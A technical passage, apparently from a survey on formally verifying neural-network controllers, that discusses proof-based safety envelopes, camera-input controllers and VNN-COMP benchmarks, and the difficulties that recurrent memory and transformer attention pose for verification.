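Mitsch writes that over-approximation accumulates and in practice limits closed-loop guarantees to seconds, which is not enough for a flight of several hours. He proposes using a theorem prover to show, as in Fulton and Platzer's method, that a set of permitted actions keeps the system safe forever. A neural network verifier then checks that every single decision is permitted. This check needs only one copy of the network, but someone still has to find a suitable set of permitted actions and a model for which the proof succeeds.

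### Cameras, memory and attention

A controller that takes camera images as input is hard to verify, partly because each image has thousands of pixels. The transition relation would also have to specify which images can follow the current one, and nobody has a formula for that. One VNN-COMP benchmark suggests a partial solution. Its generative network produces images of a vehicle from five inputs, the distance to the vehicle and a few numbers that vary the scene, so the verifier varies those inputs instead of individual pixels. The benchmark connects this generator to a network that evaluates the images. Connecting it to a controller instead would make it possible to state requirements about distance, but a proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

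Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next, pose another difficulty. Pensieve and Aurora receive their last eight or ten measurements as inputs, so an engineer can write down exactly how their history changes. A recurrent network condenses its history into numbers whose meaning comes from training. A verifier has to consider every memory state that a real history could produce, but Marzari and colleagues explain that nobody has a practical way to describe this set. If the verifier allows too many memory states, it may return spurious counterexamples. Existing methods either divide the memory into a finite set of states, whose number grows exponentially with the size of the memory, or require a known model of the environment.

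Transformers use attention, which multiplies together values computed from the inputs, so splitting ReLUs into cases is not enough to make the problem linear. They can also process histories of varying length, while most verification queries fix the number of inputs in advance. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as the largest convolutional network in the same competition. The queries about them concern single outputs and do not include an environment that responds to those outputs.
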